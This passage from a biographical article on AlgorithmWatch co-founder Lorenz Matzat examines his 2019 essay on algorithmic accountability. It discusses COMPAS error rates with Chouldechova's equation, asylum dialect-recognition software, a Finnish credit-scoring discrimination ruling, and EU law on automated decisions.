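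### JETZT STUDIOS and the end of his shareholding

In 2023 Matzat founded the company JETZT STUDIOS with the Swiss journalist Rosanna Grüter. They expected generative AI to change the media fundamentally and wanted to support journalism and non-profit organisations through the change. Matzat's work moved back towards advising the media on new technology, as he had done at OpenDataCity.

He also gave up his stake in AlgorithmWatch. The 2022 press release described him as a continuing shareholder, and his outdated profile on the website still does, but on 5 March 2024 AlgorithmWatch (2024) announced that he had left to concentrate on JETZT STUDIOS. Angela Müller, the head of the Swiss branch, had become a shareholder in February. In October 2026 AlgorithmWatch's *Shareholders* page listed her, Elmer and Spielkamp. Spielkamp called Matzat "a creative and reliable partner", and Matzat thanked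 Spielkamp, saying that building the organisation would not have been possible without him.

The size of Matzat's stake is not known. At the end of 2025 Spielkamp held half of the company and Elmer and Müller a quarter each, so Müller may have taken over Matzat's share. If it was a quarter, its nominal value was about 6,250 euros. Under the charter, a departing shareholder can get back from the company no more than the capital he paid in and the value of any contributions in kind, however much the organisation has grown.

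## His case for making automated decisions accountable

In 2019, the year of the Atlas, Matzat also published a short essay under his name alone, "Algorithmic Accountability", in *Medienbildung für alle* ("Media education for all"), a collection edited by Brüggemann, Eder and Tillmann (2019). He accepted handing tasks to machines, noting that it saves money, spares people dull work, and can make results fairer by keeping moods and prejudices out of decisions such as the selection of job applicants. He saw the danger in the tasks and rules that people give the software, because their values and prejudices can get into it on purpose or unnoticed.

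The diesel fraud was his example of a bad purpose, and he thought compulsory checks would have made it harder. He introduced it by saying that self-learning algorithms and large data sets form a "black box", a system whose workings outsiders cannot see. The engine software, however, followed fixed rules that engineers had written and the company hid from outsiders.

Matzat did not object in principle to authorities using software to forecast crime, assign university places or look for benefit fraud. He feared that badly made systems would exclude people simply because they belong to a certain group.

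### From the data set to the whole process

Matzat credited the method to Diakopoulos and his 2014 report. In *The Algorithms Beat*, Diakopoulos traces the term "algorithmic accountability" to an article he wrote for *Slate* in August 2013.

Data journalism centres on the data set, and Matzat wanted journalists to also investigate how software processes it. They would start with who commissioned a program and why, then examine its design, the data its developers tested it on and the data it runs on, and finish with its effects.

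Reporters can do part of this without seeing any code. In an audit, they vary the inputs, record the outputs and work out from the pattern how the program behaves. Suppose a reporter sends an insurer's website 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. If one postcode consistently gets the higher price, the reporter has a story, even if the company won't explain its formula. Diakopoulos advises journalists to begin with such outcomes and leave the exact mechanism for later, while Matzat gave more weight to the mechanism.

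### Why published code is not enough

Matzat supported a duty to label automated decisions but expected little from it alone. Someone who learns that a program rejected his application still doesn't know whether the decision was lawful. Publishing the code would not be enough either, because outsiders may be unable to understand complex software without other information, such as its training data. He therefore demanded documented traceability instead of transparency, as in the Atlas. He did not specify in the essay who should write the documentation, who may read it or how anyone would check it.

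Others also made this distinction. In January 2019, Krafft and Zweig (2019) used both words in the title of their paper for the German consumer organisations, *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*.

A case from Rotterdam supports Matzat's point about training data. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, reporters from Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* obtained the city's program for detecting welfare fraud, along with its training data and user manuals. They found that being a woman, having children or not being fluent in the local language contributed significantly to a high risk score.

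Matzat also liked the idea of explaining decisions to the people affected, but he thought it was not always practical. He gave the example of a self-driving car that "decided" to run over one person to protect another, and argued that an explanation would be of little use. The example is weak because, even if the explanation did not help the victim, a court would need it, and so would the engineers who had to prevent the next accident.

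### COMPAS

Matzat's main example was COMPAS, a program from the American company Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica requested the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, and compared them with later arrests. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts those above 4 as higher risk.

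Matzat reported that only about 20% of the people whom COMPAS expected to commit a violent crime had done so. For offences of every kind the figure was about 60%. He also reported that the program wrongly predicted reoffending almost twice as often for black defendants as for white ones. He dated the study to "last year", although it came out in 2016, so he had probably reused a passage from 2017. The figures for the 6,150 black and white defendants whom ProPublica could follow for two years are these:

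| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend but had a higher-risk score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended but had a low-risk score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a higher-risk score and reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

The 60% is too high because of an error in how ProPublica assembled its data. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the overall reoffending rate at 36.2% instead of 45.1%, with little change in the false positive and false negative rates. At the corrected rate, about 52% of the people with higher-risk scores would have reoffended. The error hardly affects the racial gap that concerned Matzat.

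Matzat told his readers only that Northpointe called the analysis wrong and would not disclose its calculations. He left out the company's argument that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups, as the last row of the table shows. ProPublica quoted the company as calling the unequal errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. ProPublica answered that this was true but incomplete, because a defendant cares about the risk of being wrongly labelled. The company, since renamed equivant, rejected the charge of racial bias outright in its *Response to ProPublica*.

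Matzat concluded that, because of the secrecy, nobody could establish how the racial discrimination had come about. As far as the gap in the first row is concerned, he was mistaken. Two years before his essay, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, had explained it using ProPublica's published data and one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV is the precision, the share of people with higher-risk scores who reoffend. FNR is the miss rate, the share of reoffenders with low scores. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders with higher-risk scores.

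If the base rate is 50%, 500 of 1,000 people reoffend. With a miss rate of 40%, the program flags 300 of them. With a precision of 60%, those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly. Those 200 are 40% of the 500 who do not reoffend.

In a group with a base rate of 40% and everything else unchanged, the program flags 400 people. Of these, 240 are among the 400 who reoffend and 160 are among the 600 who do not, so the false positive rate is about 27%. The program's precision and the share of reoffenders it misses are the same in both groups, but the false positive rates differ by 13 percentage points.

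In Broward County the base rates were 51% for black and 39% for white defendants. The actual gap, 45% against 23%, is wider than in the example because the miss rates also differed. That difference can also arise without hidden bias in the formula. With one cut-off for everyone, a group with generally higher scores tends to have fewer misses and more false alarms. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) point out in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that a simple model using only a defendant's age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

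The equation does not show that COMPAS is fair, though. The data record arrests, and police never identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates are misleading. She also found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high.

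The formula would help explain the remainder, and on this point Matzat was right about secrecy. Without it, Rudin and colleagues had to reconstruct COMPAS in part from its scores. They found that the score does not seem to rise or fall with age in a straight line, although the maker had stated that it did and ProPublica had assumed so. After allowing for this, they concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race. Other researchers described the program as using 137 inputs, and equivant complained in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these play no part in the risk prediction, which it could have shown by publishing the formula.

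But publication would not remove the unequal error rates. Chouldechova calculates that lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the level for white defendants, while keeping precision equal, would mean missing about 70% of black reoffenders. The alternative is to accept unequal precision, for instance by setting different cut-offs. A legislature or a court, rather than a programmer, has to decide which errors matter most and choose between these options.

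Matzat's case for examining the whole process is therefore stronger than his complaint about secrecy. For example, Northpointe sold a separate version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County used the men's version for everybody, which a reporter who read only the code would have missed. Within two years, 61.2% of men labelled high-risk had reoffended but only 47.5% of women with the same label, so it overstated women's risk of reoffending.

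### The dialect software

Matzat was careless with another error rate. Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees uses software to judge from an asylum seeker's dialect whether they come from the region they named. Citing a 2018 article by the journalist Anna Biselli, Matzat gave the office's own error rate as 20%, with "false positive" in brackets. He took this to mean that a wrong assessment is used in the decision on residence in about 20 of 100 cases.

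That is correct if 20% of all results are wrong. But if "positive" means a suspicion of lying, the false positive rate is the share of truthful applicants whom the software flags as possibly lying. Matzat treated the two rates as the same, and the difference matters to the official who reads the result.

Suppose 90 of 100 applicants tell the truth and the software wrongly flags 20% of them, or 18 people. If it also flags 8 of the 10 who lie, the official has 26 suspicious results, and 18 of them, or 69%, are wrong. The share of liars is invented, but the lower it is, the more likely a suspicion is to be wrong. Matzat's team had made the same kind of calculation for the cameras at Südkreuz station, and repeating it here would have strengthened his argument.

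### A refused loan in Finland

AlgorithmWatch's profile of Matzat lists one article by him, about a Finnish man in his thirties whom Svea Ekonomi refused credit for building materials in July 2015. The man later found out why the program had turned him down. Error rates can't explain why a program rejected a particular person, because they describe groups.

According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told the man that it did not have to justify its decision, then referred to a score from an outside service. He had no record of missed payments, so the service had scored him by his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence. It gave Finnish speakers fewer points than Swedish speakers, and men fewer than women because men default more often. Nobody had asked about his income. He would have got the loan if he had been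 a woman or a Swedish speaker.

Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year and took the case to a tribunal, which found multiple discrimination. The tribunal banned the practice and threatened the company with a fine of 100,000 euros. The article dates the ruling to April 2018, but the European Data Protection Board gives 21 March. The company announced an appeal but never filed one. The ombudsman called the ruling the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending, according to Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, but did not consider the company's procedure exceptional.

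It is uncertain how much of the article Matzat wrote. It has no byline and is labelled as an excerpt from an AlgorithmWatch report, in which the chapter *Finland* (Ruckenstein and Velkova, 2019) tells the story in nearly the same words. The chapter lacks the company's response and the conclusions about credit scoring, so those are the passages Matzat is most likely to have written.

The article concludes that lenders may rely only on scores that include the applicant's own credit history. If the applicant has none, a service may still calculate a score, but the lender cannot base its decision on that score alone. The article presents this rule as a consequence of the ruling, though it can also be read as a proposal. Lenders could follow it without much difficulty by asking first-time borrowers what they earn.

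The ruling dealt with discrimination and left the question of the man's right to an explanation to another authority. EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* reports that in 2019 Finland's data protection ombudsman ordered the company to tell a complainant how its automated decision worked, what role it played and what its consequences were. An applicant can use this information more easily than code.

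### "Automated decision-making" or "artificial intelligence"?

Matzat preferred to speak of automated decision-making rather than artificial intelligence, partly because systems that few people would call intelligent can still affect lives, as when a man was refused a loan because of the Finnish points system. Matzat argued that what matters for society is that people let machines prepare or carry out decisions, whether the machine is a neural network or a simple program that weighs and sorts data by fixed rules. He also found "artificial intelligence" too vague. Some people credited it with almost magical powers, and since the German government's 2018 AI strategy the term had come to cover nearly everything digital. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society 2019* (2019), his colleagues also objected that "intelligence" suggests human-like intentions.

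In the essay, Matzat reported that some people thought machine learning had exhausted its potential and expected an "AI winter", a period when interest in the technology collapses. He did not say whether he agreed, but in the Atlas, which he edited, AlgorithmWatch doubted that the excitement would last very long.

Matzat's case for making automated decisions accountable has lasted. As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and over a billion people use AI.

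The core of Matzat's argument does not depend on the forecast. A loan applicant who is refused needs to know why, whether the lender uses a points table or a neural network. But Matzat was thinking of software that somebody commissions for a particular purpose, which lets a journalist compare the results with what the client asked for. If an official asks a general-purpose chatbot to summarise an asylum file, software becomes part of the decision although nobody commissioned it for that job, and the maker's documentation may not cover this use.

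It is unclear whether Matzat has ever commented on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and any views his former colleagues hold on the subject cannot be taken as his. In the essay he noted only that people dispute whether machines can match human autonomy, and the harms he discussed were mostly discrimination, fraud and error.

### What the law has changed

In 2019, Matzat asked whether credit scoring by agencies such as Schufa, Germany's leading one, was already among the automated decisions that worried him. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions, but he reported that critics found its exceptions too wide and its right to information too weak. An agency could also argue that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision.

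Advisense's *5 Years of GDPR* (2023) describes the case that tested this argument. A lender refused someone a loan on the basis of a Schufa score, and Schufa would not disclose the data and methods behind it, calling them trade secrets. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act, so the applicant sued. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 7 December 2023 (Advisense, *Legal Shift*, 2023) that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, and that the agency must then comply with the rules (Moloney, *Navigating the Crossroads*, 2024).

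This largely answers Matzat's question about Schufa. It does not provide traceability as he uses the term, because the regulation protects the person being scored but does not give journalists access to the formula.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to requiring the documentation he wanted. Its high-risk category includes software that assesses creditworthiness and certain systems for examining asylum applications and estimating the risk of reoffending. Makers must keep technical documentation, and people can demand an explanation of such a system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. But the documentation is for the authorities, and the press has no right to it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so there is little evidence yet of how they work in practice.

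Matzat expected society to depend on algorithmic accountability until suitable rules and supervisors existed. Few German newsrooms have taken up the work. Christina Elmer, who teaches data journalism in Dortmund, told AlgorithmWatch that such projects take a lot of time and often attract fewer readers than they deserve. In 2018 AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation asked people to donate their Schufa records, and analysing them took data teams from *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk. No record shows whether Matzat took part.

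He wanted media educators as well as journalists to take up the subject. In the essay he suggested that educators let groups build a sorting process out of Lego, or play a game in which everyone passes through a chain of decisions the group agreed on beforehand. A class could play the Finnish case this way, with points for age, sex and language, and see who gets the loan.
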